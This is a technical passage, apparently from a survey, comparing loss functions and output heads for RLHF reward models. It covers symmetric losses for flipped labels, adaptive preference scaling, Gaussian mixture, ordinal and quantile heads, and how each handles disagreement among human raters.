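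Root laws cannot be heavy-tailed here, because with Student-t or Cauchy grades $e^{r\Delta}$ grows faster than $f(r)$ shrinks, which makes the integral infinite. Robustness comes instead from limiting the grades. On a scale from −1 to 1, no single comparison can pull with a strength above 2. Fageot and colleagues also prove that, with the Gaussian penalty on scores, adding or changing one comparison moves the list of scores by a distance of at most $4\sqrt2\,r_{\max}\sigma^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the top grade. This is about 5.7 when $r_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$. The bound grows without limit as the penalty weakens, so a cap on the pull is not enough by itself to make the scores stable. With Gaussian grades, no such bound exists at any penalty.

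In this family too, the best margin stretches as the grade approaches 1. If equally good answers receive every grade from −1 to 1 with equal probability, the best margin is 1.8 for a grade of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Bareilles and colleagues prove that a grade of 1 always pushes the margin up, so it has no best margin. They contrast this with IPO, a method for training a policy directly on preferences, whose loss $(1-\Delta)^2$ pulls every margin towards 1, even one that would otherwise be larger. IPO therefore keeps the margins of unanimous pairs from growing without limit, but it no longer distinguishes strong preferences from slight ones.

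The main user of these models is Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos and say which one a recommender should show more often. It offers 21 grades, a compromise between detail and ease of use. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations with 500 items, the error in the recovered scores fell as the number of grades rose, and a light penalty did slightly better than none. But they generated the data from their own model, so the simulated raters used the grades exactly as the model assumes. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that plain binary feedback can outperform graded comparisons at recovering a ranking. The two results are compatible, because a ranking requires only the order of the scores.

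For language-model developers, the larger limitation is that these estimators do not generalise to new items. They score each item separately, and *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) points out that an item nobody has compared receives a score of zero. A neural reward model trained with the same loss can score new answers, but the stability bound does not automatically apply to it.

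### Symmetric losses for flipped labels

Outliers in comparison data are usually flipped labels, where the rater meant A and the dataset records B. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, handle them by giving up the likelihood altogether. Let $z$ be the margin in favour of the answer that the label names. They call a loss symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=K$ for some constant $K$. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{z})$ is an example, with $K=1$. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss on a pair is

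$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same reward model minimises both. The logistic loss lacks this property, so flips change which model minimises it.

The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1. For a label that contradicts the model by 5, the size of its gradient is 0.007, about a thirtieth of the Cauchy loss's, so in practice such labels barely affect training.

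With unlimited data covering every pair, and a majority that agrees with the true reward, the best model under a symmetric loss ranks all answers correctly. Under the usual KL-penalised objective, any reward that ranks answers correctly leads to a policy better than the starting model. That policy may still be far from the best one, because the best policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

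The proof assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair. The rate can still depend on which answer comes first, because swapping two answers also swaps the label and the two rates average out. The proof therefore covers a rater who favours whichever answer appears on the left, if the order is random, but not one who always picks GPT-4's answer over GPT-3.5's, which Nishimori and colleagues give as a motivating case. Whenever the GPT-3.5 answer is better, that rater's label is wrong with probability 1, which is outside the range the theorem allows. A reward model can also recognise GPT-4's style from the text and learn the bias as if it were quality.

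They tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win, and on two preference datasets for language models, Anthropic's HH and UltraFeedback. In each test they flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. The digit columns show accuracy, and the other columns show how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the policy's answers to reference answers, both as percentages.

| Loss | Digits, no flips | Digits, 40% | HH, no flips | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
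|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2 | 68.8 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On digits, the sigmoid loss is ahead by 1.4 points without flips and 10.5 points with 40% flips, as the theory predicts. The language results support the theory less strongly. About half of the sigmoid loss's advantage at 40% is present with no added flips, perhaps because the original labels contain errors or because the loss helps for some other reason. These experiments also used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs and treats a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward.

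### A wrong label or a near-tie?

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour answer A. A may be clearly better and the other 40% of the labels mistakes, or the two answers may be about equally good and the raters disagreed about which was better. The counts are the same in both cases, so any loss that depends only on the label and the margin treats them alike.

Each loss in effect builds in one of the two explanations. For a 60–40 split, Bradley–Terry treats the pair as a near-tie and gives it a margin of 0.41, while the Cauchy link gives it 0.32. Under a symmetric loss, the expected loss is $0.2\,\ell(\Delta)+0.4K$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so the split pushes the margin up without limit, just as a 99–1 split does. This is why the guarantee covers only the ranking. Pushing the margin up this way is right when the disagreement comes from flipped labels, but it turns a slight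 preference into a decisive one when the pair is a real near-tie.

Near-ties could account for much of what looks like noise. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model generated 300,000 labels, and 33.6% of them contradicted the order of the true scores, even though the simulated raters never misclicked or misread anything. A developer who treated those contradictory labels as errors and chose a loss that ignores them would discard information about how close the answers were.

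Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real raters mislabel similar answers more often than distinct ones, which breaks the assumption of a constant flip rate. This pattern can help tell the explanations apart, because slips also occur on pairs with an obvious winner. The developer can estimate how common slips are by mixing in some questions with known answers, and then include them in the likelihood, for example as $P(A\text{ preferred})=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. With a slip rate $\varepsilon$ of 5%, a label that contradicts a reward difference of 5 has a loss of 2.9, almost the same as under the Cauchy link, and the loss never exceeds 3.0 however large the difference.

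Knowing the flip rate may not help much. Nishimori and colleagues also tested rDPO, a different correction of the logistic loss for a known flip rate, and gave it the true rate. At a 40% flip rate, it scored 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, no better than uncorrected DPO.

### Different losses for open-ended and clear-cut prompts

The right spread of scores also depends on the prompt. Scores for answers to a question about the capital of France should cluster at "right" and "wrong", whereas scores for stories about a friend should range from poor to excellent. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, found that a network trained on rankings long enough to fit them all ends up with the same distribution of scores for every prompt, which they call reward collapse.

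An example with four answers, ranked from best to worst, shows why. Their scores $r_1, \dots, r_4$ lie between 0 and 1, and training maximises the sum of $U(\text{score difference})$ over all six pairs, for some increasing function $U$. The best scores depend on $U$ but not on the prompt. If $U(z)=z$, the sum is $3r_1+r_2-r_3-3r_4$, which is largest when the top two answers score 1 and the bottom two score 0. If $U(z)=-1/z$, small gaps lower the sum sharply, and the best scores are 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.

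Song and colleagues therefore propose choosing $U$ by type of prompt, with $z$ for closed-ended prompts, $-1/z$ for open-ended ones and the usual logistic loss for a mixture. Writers sometimes call the open-ended choice a heavy-tailed loss. The name fits in that the Cauchy link's loss has the same shape, about $1/(\pi z)$, for a correctly ordered pair with a large margin. But the purpose of $-1/z$ here is to spread scores evenly within a fixed range, not to handle outlying labels. Without the fixed range, the same tail stretches the margins of lopsided pairs.

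*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives some support for treating the two kinds of prompt differently. It trained policies on hand-built rewards and found that policies rewarded for length on every prompt scored lower on a stronger reward model than policies trained with a reward that distinguished open-ended from closed-ended prompts. The experiment changed the reward itself, not the loss used to learn a reward.

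### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, object that someone has to label every prompt as open or closed, and that many prompts are both. Their alternative gives each pair its own scale $\tau$, which training learns along with the scores. For a pair whose chosen answer leads by $\Delta$, the loss is

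$$\min_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\;\tau\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right)+\rho\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is a negative constant that rewards a large scale. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer one answer, the best margin is $\tau$ times the usual Bradley–Terry margin, with $\tau$ at its lower limit for divided pairs and at its upper limit for lopsided ones. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and $\rho=-0.5$, the switch comes at a preference of about 80%. A 75% preference then gets a margin of 0.11 and a 99% preference gets 23, a ratio of 209. The Cauchy link's ratio was 31.8. Here the stretching is deliberate: Hong and colleagues want large differences for clear preferences and small ones for ambiguous pairs.

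Most pairs have only one label, so $p$ is unknown and training must set $\tau$ from the current margin. With the same settings, the best scale between the limits is the absolute margin divided by 1.39, whichever answer the label favours. A flipped label on a pair with an obvious winner therefore gets the same large scale as a correct one. When the margin contradicts the label by 5, the label's pull is 0.80, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary logistic loss. The method shrinks the margins of near-ties but offers little protection against wrong labels.

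They tested it on three simulated robots, with labels generated from the known true reward and ten random seeds per task. The table shows the policy's true return, first when they selected the settings by the policy's return and then when they selected them by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Robot | Logistic, by return | Adaptive, by return | Logistic, by accuracy | Adaptive, by accuracy |
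|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss performs better in every comparison. With selection by return, accuracy was nearly the same for both losses, and slightly lower for the adaptive loss on two of the robots. The benefit therefore came from the size of the score differences, about which a symmetric loss gives no guarantee, and not from getting more pairs right.

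They also combined the adaptive loss with DPO on Llama-2 7B, for summaries and dialogue, and Claude 3 preferred the resulting answers more often than those from ordinary DPO. The learned scales rose with annotators' recorded confidence. Two of their summary pairs show how much the adaptive loss widens the gap between clear and ambiguous comparisons. In the clear pair, the rejected summary repeats the word "obnoxiously" until it runs out of space. In the ambiguous pair, the two summaries are nearly the same. Ordinary DPO learned margins of 1.13 for the clear pair and 0.385 for the ambiguous one, a ratio of about three. The adaptive version learned 30.4 and 0.031, a ratio of almost a thousand.

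*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) similarly adjusts the margin for each pair when training on role-playing dialogue. It subtracts the margin from the score difference before applying the logistic curve, and sets it higher when the model's own next-word predictions favour the chosen answer. The paper reports a 13% improvement over plain Bradley–Terry at ranking preferences. Like the adaptive scale, this method uses the model's confidence in place of the raters', so it treats a pair as clear-cut when the model is confident, even if the raters are split.

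## How does a mixture likelihood represent raters who split?

A mixture likelihood, unlike a loss with a single centre, can put one peak at the three 0s that the political joke received and another at the two 4s. The extra peak helps only if real ratings cluster like this, which is hard to establish.

### Do real ratings have several peaks?

Most preference datasets publish one label per item, which hides any clusters among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual annotations behind two datasets. HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer from 0 to 4, while MultiPref raters compared two answers and recorded a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie.

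*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the annotations on one item fall into separate groups. The table gives percentages of items. "Far apart" means that ratings differ by at least 2 points in HelpSteer2 and that judgements favour opposite answers in MultiPref.

| Dataset and question | Far apart | Separated clusters | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43.5 | 28.2 | 24.3 |
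| HelpSteer2, correctness | 42.0 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| MultiPref, overall | 45.6 | 37.2 | 11.4 |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 42.8 | 34.4 | 9.9 |

They conclude that disagreement is often clustered and is more than small fluctuation around a mean. Disagreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge, since they were unanimous about harmlessness on 87.1% of MultiPref items. That may only mean that neither answer was harmful.

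These percentages are weaker evidence than they would be with fifty raters per item, because HelpSteer2 has only three to five per answer and MultiPref has four per pair, so gaps can appear by chance. Suppose every answer had the same single-peaked distribution of ratings: 5% are 0, 20% are 1, 50% are 2, 20% are 3 and 5% are 4. If three raters were drawn from it, their highest and lowest ratings would differ by at least 2 points 42% of the time, and 24% of the time there would be a gap, meaning a rating between two of theirs that none of them chose. The observed figures for helpfulness are 43.5% and 28.2%. The second comparison is rough, because it assumes that one unused rating is enough to separate two clusters.

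The MultiPref figures are even weaker evidence about peaks, because raters often disagree when two answers are equally good. If four raters each chose by tossing a coin, they would fail to be unanimous 87.5% of the time.

Small panels can also miss a real split. If 60% of all raters would give the joke a 0 and 40% would give it a 4, three raters would still all agree 28% of the time.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) added two raters whenever the first three disagreed by more than 2 points, and averaged 3.41 raters per answer. About a fifth of the answers must therefore have needed the extra raters, compared with 11% under the shared single-peaked distribution above. So some answers probably divide raters more than others do, although a wider single peak on those answers would explain the figure as well as multiple peaks would.

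The team then applied the three-most-similar rule, which would remove both 4s from the joke's ratings. Its filters and other quality checks excluded about half of all annotations, so anyone who wants to model splits between raters needs the individual annotations rather than the published labels.

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs by hand, which gives more direct evidence about where disagreement comes from. They found that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In one pair, the two responses to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. Raters' preferences could easily form two peaks here, one for detail and one for brevity, but they could also form one broad peak if most people prefer a length in between.

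### How a mixture density head works

A mixture density head is a final layer that outputs a whole distribution of ratings instead of one score. Thabet, Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2019), in *Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imaginary Rollouts for Human-Robot Interaction*, use one in robotics, where the same action can lead to several different outcomes. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the head outputs a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$ for each of $K$ Gaussian components. The predicted density of a rating $r$ is

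$$p(r\mid x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal N(r;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The widths must also be positive. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (Bahl, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which uses mixtures to approximate slow calculations in particle physics, ensures this by having the network output the logarithm of each width.

The loss on a rating is $-\log p(r\mid x,y)$, the negative logarithm of the weighted sum. Its gradient pulls the centre of component $k$ towards the rating with strength

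$$\gamma_k\,\frac{|r-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k^2},\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{w_k\,\mathcal N(r;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{p(r\mid x,y)}.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is component $k$'s share of the total density at that rating. A rating therefore mainly trains the component with the largest share.

Suppose two components start at 1 and 3, with equal weights and widths of 1. At a rating of 0, the lower component has 98% of the density, so the rating pulls the lower centre down with a strength of 0.98 and the upper one with a strength of only 0.05. Similarly, the 4s pull the upper centre up strongly and the lower one weakly. The centres move towards 0 and 4, and the weights towards 0.6 and 0.4. The 4s then have little effect on the critics' peak because the upper component fits them.

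Whether a mixture captures a split between raters depends on where its components start. If two components start with the same centre, width and weight, every rating gives them the same gradient, and they never separate. If they start at 2 and 10, with equal weights and standard deviations of 1, the component at 10 has only about one ten-millionth of the responsibility for a rating of 4. Training on such ratings then lowers its weight and barely moves its centre, so the mixture is effectively a single Gaussian. Spreading the initial centres across the rating scale makes both problems less likely.

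Bahl and colleagues also describe a version in which all components share one centre and differ only in width. This version has the same structure as the Student-t distribution, and neither can represent a split between raters.

### Likelihoods for the five ratings

For the ratings 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, the average log-likelihood shows how well each noise model covers the data. Higher is better.

| Fitted noise model | Average log-likelihood |
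|---|---|
| Laplace, centred on 0 | −2.16 |
| One Gaussian, centred on 1.6 | −2.09 |
| Two Gaussians at 0 and 4, width 0.5 | −0.90 |
| The same, width 0.1 | 0.71 |
| The same, width 0.01 | 3.01 |

The mixture with a width of 0.5 makes each rating about 3.3 times as probable as the single Gaussian does, in geometric average. It also splits the total variance of 4.09 into 0.25 within the groups and 3.84 between them. Its mean is still 1.6, the same score that squared error gives, so the extra peak makes no difference to a policy that receives only the mean.

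### Spikes on whole numbers

The last two rows of the table show a serious flaw. Each time the widths shrink by a factor of ten, the average log-likelihood rises by 2.3, without limit. The formal best fit is therefore a pair of infinitely thin spikes at 0 and 4, which assigns zero probability to a future rater choosing 1, 2 or 3.

Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture can collapse in this way on any ratings, because one component can shrink onto a single rating while another covers the rest. Whole-number ratings make the problem worse, since every rating is exactly one of five values. For the mildly dull answer, with marks of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an unrestricted mixture puts one spike at 1 and another at 2, representing the raters as two camps when they hardly disagreed.

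The simplest remedy is again a floor on the widths. Half a point is a natural choice on this scale, because two Gaussians of equal width merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two widths apart, so two components of width 0.5 centred on neighbouring ratings form a single peak. With this floor, the best two-component fit to the dull answer has both centres at 1.6, while the joke keeps its peaks at 0 and 4. The joke's widths are exactly at the floor, though, so they come from the developer's choice rather than the data, and the −0.90 in the table is partly a result of that choice.

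Binning removes the incentive to form spikes. Instead of the density at a rating, the loss uses the probability of landing within half a point of it:

$$P(r)=\sum_k w_k\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{r+\frac12-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\frac12-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian below $z$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. For the five ratings, the binned average is −2.09 for one Gaussian, −1.05 for the mixture with a width of 0.5, and −0.67 for widths of 0.1 and 0.01 alike. No model that predicts the same distribution for all five raters can do better than −0.67, so shrinking the widths further gains nothing.

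If five very narrow components are fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the head learns only their weights and becomes a five-way classifier. This also avoids spikes, but it loses the order of the ratings. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that the usual classification loss does not account for a 3 being closer to a 4 than to a 1. A binned mixture with moderate widths keeps that order because each component gives some probability to the ratings next to its centre.

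### Testing a mixture on ratings it has not seen

A two-component mixture has five free parameters and a Gaussian has two, so a better fit to the joke's five ratings is weak evidence for the mixture. It is fairer to compare the models by the likelihood they assign to ratings that the developer held back. The table shows the log-likelihood of a sixth rater's rating under the models fitted to the first five.

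| Sixth rating | One Gaussian | Mixture, width 0.5 | Mixture, width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.93 | −0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1 | −1.64 | −2.74 | −49 |
| 2 | −1.61 | −8.2 | −199 |
| 4 | −2.34 | −1.14 | 0.47 |

The mixture predicts a new rater's score better if that rater joins one of the camps and worse if the rater is a moderate. With a component width of 0.1, a single moderate rating produces a very large loss. Testing on held-out ratings therefore penalizes a model that puts too little probability between the camps.

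Testing on held-out ratings does not reveal every spike, because those ratings are also whole numbers. If the sixth rating is 0 or 4, the narrower mixture scores even better for that reason alone. Held-out likelihood reliably indicates the number of components only after binning, or when every model has the same width floor.

Bahl and colleagues use a related check, which they call empirical coverage. They count how often held-out values fall inside the region where the model places, say, 80% of its probability. If far fewer than 80% do, the model is overconfident. A developer could run a similar check on ratings by collecting the answers for which the head predicts that 40% of ratings will be 4s and measuring what share of their ratings were 4s.

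### What one Gaussian with a learned width leaves out

A simpler alternative keeps one peak and lets its width vary between answers. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model, URM, predicts a centre and a log-width for each of HelpSteer2's five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity).

Different patterns of ratings can produce the same wide Gaussian. Suppose sixteen raters score each of two answers. Eight give the first answer a 1 and eight give it a 3. The second answer gets one 0, four 1s, six 2s, four 3s and one 4. Both sets of ratings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a perfectly fitted Gaussian head outputs the same distribution for both. That Gaussian peaks at 2, which was the most common rating for the second answer, even though nobody gave the first answer a 2.

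Extreme splits are easier to recognise because the scale is bounded. No single-peaked distribution on the ratings 0 to 4 has a standard deviation above 1.5. The joke's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.96, which is possible only if they cluster at both ends. A developer could in principle flag such answers from the Gaussian's width alone, provided the width measures disagreement between raters.

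The width of the predicted distribution often reflects the model's own lack of knowledge as well as disagreement among raters. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a 2026 survey of uncertainty in language models, describes URM's variance as a signal of the intrinsic ambiguity in human data. But when Lou and colleagues gave URM multiplication problems, which they chose because language models handle them poorly, its predicted spread was much larger than on familiar HelpSteer2 answers. One of their examples, 233 × 6124 = 1,426,892, is correct, so raters with a calculator would have no reason to disagree about it. The extra spread does no harm when the aim is to discard unreliable scores, which is how Lou and colleagues mainly use it, but it makes the width a poor measure of whether people are divided.

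How they trained the predicted Gaussian's width also matters. They compared the Gaussian likelihood with squared error on a score drawn at random from the predicted Gaussian. They started each version from two existing reward models and tested it on RewardBench.

| Output layer and loss | From Skywork | From FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, squared error | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian, likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
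| Gaussian, squared error on sampled scores | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The sampled version scores best, but it does not learn how raters vary. Its average loss is $(\mu-r)^2+\sigma^2$, which always falls as the width $\sigma$ shrinks, and Lou and colleagues report that the width dropped to around 0.01. They also merged the weights of two training runs for this version but not for the likelihood version, so the gap between the two may not come from the loss alone. The likelihood version kept a reasonable width but did slightly worse than a model that outputs a single score.

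A benchmark of fixed preferences doesn't measure whether a model detects disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained several kinds of reward model on all of HelpSteer2's individual annotations and measured how well each identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The metric is the probability that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that output a single score got 0.48 to 0.49, two Gaussian heads got 0.57 and 0.58, and a five-way classifier got 0.65.

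The classifier's measure of divisiveness is the probability of the lowest rating times that of the highest. This is large only when both ends of the scale have substantial probability, which a Gaussian cannot give them without also giving it to the middle. The result fits the idea that the shape of the distribution carries information that its width does not. However, the comparison is confounded because the Gaussian heads used a different formula for divisiveness and the classifier was a little less accurate at predicting preferences (65.9%, against 68.4% for the better Gaussian head). Zhang and colleagues did not test a Gaussian mixture. Ordinal, quantile and diffusion heads can also represent the shape.

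### What a single label per answer can teach

Most developers do not have five ratings per answer. The original HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per answer, and *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly keeps one of MultiPref's four annotations per pair to imitate typical data collection.

One rating is not enough to tell whether raters split on an answer. If the joke's only rating is a 4, the mixture that best fits that rating alone is a spike at 4. A network can still learn about splits because it shares parameters across answers. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 blunt political jokes with one rating each, 600 of them 0s and 400 of them 4s. If the network cannot predict which jokes will get which rating, its loss is lowest when it assigns each joke a 60% chance of a 0 and a 40% chance of a 4.

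That prediction has two possible explanations. Every joke may divide raters 60–40, or everyone may agree that 600 of the jokes are bad and 400 are good, for reasons the network has not learned to recognise. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so no choice of mixture, width floor or number of components can distinguish them. The difference matters because more training data might teach the network to tell good jokes from bad in the second case, but it would not remove the raters' disagreement in the first.

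A second rating on some of the jokes would show whether the peaks come from raters who split on each joke or from a mix of good and bad jokes. If every joke divides raters, two raters of the same joke will disagree 48% of the time, and if each joke is either good or bad, they will never disagree. The developer has to make this comparison separately, because the usual loss sums over individual ratings without accounting for which ones belong to the same joke. A few hundred repeated ratings would be enough, so a developer with a fixed budget can still label most jokes only once.

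Averaging several raters' scores is worse than keeping one raw rating per joke. If three raters give a joke 0 and two give it 4, a dataset that records only the mean labels it 1.6, and a mixture trained on such labels will put a peak at a score no rater gave. Single raw ratings preserve the overall mix of 0s and 4s, though they cannot show which jokes are divisive.

The head predicts a low peak and a high peak for each answer separately, so the components do not correspond to groups of people, even with many ratings per answer. The people who enjoyed one joke may dislike the next. Finding stable groups requires either knowing who gave each rating or fitting a mixture over groups whose members share preferences across many answers.

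## Do ordinal, quantile and diffusion outputs capture disagreement better?

A developer using a mixture head has to choose how many peaks there can be, where they start and how narrow they can get. Three other designs avoid those choices. An ordinal model gives each rating its own probability. A quantile model predicts the values below which 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the ratings fall. A diffusion model turns random noise into sample ratings. All three can represent the split over the political joke that three raters marked 0 and two marked 4, but whether they learn to do so depends on the loss and the labels.

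### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents OPRM, an ordinal model that prompts a language model to score an answer from 1 to 9. OPRM takes the probabilities the language model gives the nine digits as the next token and rescales them to sum to 1, so it needs no new output layer.

OPRM learns from comparisons. Let $p_c(i)$ be the probability that the chosen answer's rating is $i$, and $p_r(j)$ the probability that the rejected answer's rating is $j$. If the two ratings are independent, the chosen answer gets the higher one with probability

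$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}p_r(j).$$

The inner sum is the chance that the rejected answer's rating falls below $i$. Training minimises $-\log P$. OPRM ranks answers after training by the mean of each answer's rating distribution. Ranking by the most probable digit instead produced so many ties that accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

The developers trained OPRM on 130,000 examples, using four sizes of Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o used as a judge (71.3) and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model (70.5). Those models differ from OPRM in base model and training data as well as loss. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with a Bradley–Terry loss gave scores 1.1 to 2.1 points lower, which is a better estimate of what the ordinal loss adds.

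A second version also uses labels of good, normal or bad for each answer, and concentrates its probability on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. On the general benchmarks, where the labels came mainly from GPT-4o, this changed the average by −0.3 to +0.7 points. It helped more on role-playing dialogue, where six human experts labelled the answers. The table gives average scores on 500 role-playing questions, with all results using the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

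| Loss | Role-play training data | General data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by quality gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The weighted Bradley–Terry loss uses the same quality labels as OPRM, multiplying a pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10. OPRM outperforms it by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

### OPRM's loss favours a single spike

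The developers also claim that OPRM can capture disagreement between annotators, because its nine probabilities can form several peaks. The gradient of its loss works against this. The derivative of $P$ with respect to the chosen answer's probability of rating $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_c(k)}=P(s_r<k),$$

where $s_r$ is the rejected answer's rating. This never decreases as $k$ rises. Moving a small probability $\epsilon$ from $k$ to $k+1$ raises $P$ by $\epsilon\,p_r(k)$, which is never negative. So whatever the rejected answer's distribution, no distribution for the chosen answer does better than a spike at 9. By the same reasoning, the best distribution for the rejected answer is a spike at 1.

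On OPRM's scale, the joke could have 60% of its probability on 1 and 40% on 9, while a dull answer is certain to get a 5. If the joke is labeled the winner, the loss is $-\log 0.4=0.92$, and moving the joke's lower peak up to 9 reduces it to zero. If the dull answer is labeled the winner, moving the joke's upper peak down to 1 also reduces the loss to zero. Either way, a single label pushes the model to remove one of the two peaks.

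The loss pushes scores apart less as the two distributions separate. A chosen answer at 6 already has zero loss against a rejected answer at 5. Real scores are also less extreme because all answers share the network's parameters. In one of the developers' examples, OPRM scores two correct answers to a grammar question, giving the chosen one 8.1 and the rejected one 6.8. The developers prove that the loss pushes scores apart and present this as an advantage, because large gaps give reinforcement learning a strong signal.

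Several conflicting labels on the same pair would change the optimum. If 40% of raters preferred the joke to the dull answer, the two-peaked distribution above would fit their labels perfectly. But the same loss can produce peaks that look like disagreement when raters agree about quality. Suppose everyone thinks two answers deserve a 5, and raters forced to choose pick at random. Giving both answers a 5 with certainty makes $P$ zero and the loss infinite, because the formula doesn't count ties. One of the best fits keeps the first answer at 5 and gives the second a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 9.

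The developers use "disagreement" in a narrower sense than a split over which answer is better. In their example, two annotators prefer the same answer, but one rates the rejected answer normal and the other rates it bad. The basic loss uses only which answer won, so it can't capture even this narrower disagreement. The developers treat quality labels that contradict the preference as errors and remove them (under 0.1% of their data). The role-play labels also required agreement from at least two experts, which removes more disagreement.

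OPRM's probabilities seem useful as a measure of confidence. On RewardBench, the average gap between its confidence in a quality level and how often that level was right fell from 10.6 points to 5.2 with the quality labels. That test compares each answer with a single verified label, so it measures how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether people disagree.

### Quantile regression and crossing quantiles

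Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, learns from ratings. His Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predicts 19 quantiles of the ratings, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. For a quantile level $\tau$, a prediction $q$ and a mark $r$, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(r,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(r-q), & r\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-r), & r<q.\end{cases}$$

Each mark above the prediction pulls it up with strength $\tau$, and each mark below pulls it down with strength $1-\tau$. The pulls balance when a fraction $\tau$ of the marks lie below the prediction. At $\tau=0.5$ the loss is half the L1 loss, and the pulls balance at the median.

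For the five raters, three marks lie below any prediction between 0 and 4 and two lie above, so the slope of the loss there is $3(1-\tau)-2\tau=3-5\tau$. Every predicted quantile below 60% is therefore 0 and every one above it is 4, while the 60% quantile can lie anywhere in between. The jump from 0 to 4 shows the split without requiring a preset number of peaks. Whole-number ratings also don't cause spikes, because this loss doesn't use a density that could be inflated at those values.

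QRM fits each quantile separately, so its predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Suppose the 50% quantile is $2+z$ and the 60% quantile is $2.2+0.8z$, where $z$ is some feature of the answer. At $z=0$ they are in the right order, but at $z=2$ they are 4 and 3.8, and it is impossible for half the ratings to fall below 4 while 60% fall below 3.8. QRM's quantiles are linear functions of the encoder's features, so any two that are not parallel must cross somewhere, though possibly far from any real answer. Sorting the predictions restores a valid order and leaves their mean unchanged, so crossing matters only to someone who uses the shape of the distribution.

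QRM also combines 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. A small network uses the prompt to set a weight for each attribute, and each final quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions. If an answer is certain to get 0 for safety and 4 for helpfulness, an equal mixture has peaks at 0 and 4, while the equally weighted average of the quantiles has one peak at 2. Averaging therefore hides the conflict between attributes, although a split within one attribute can survive.

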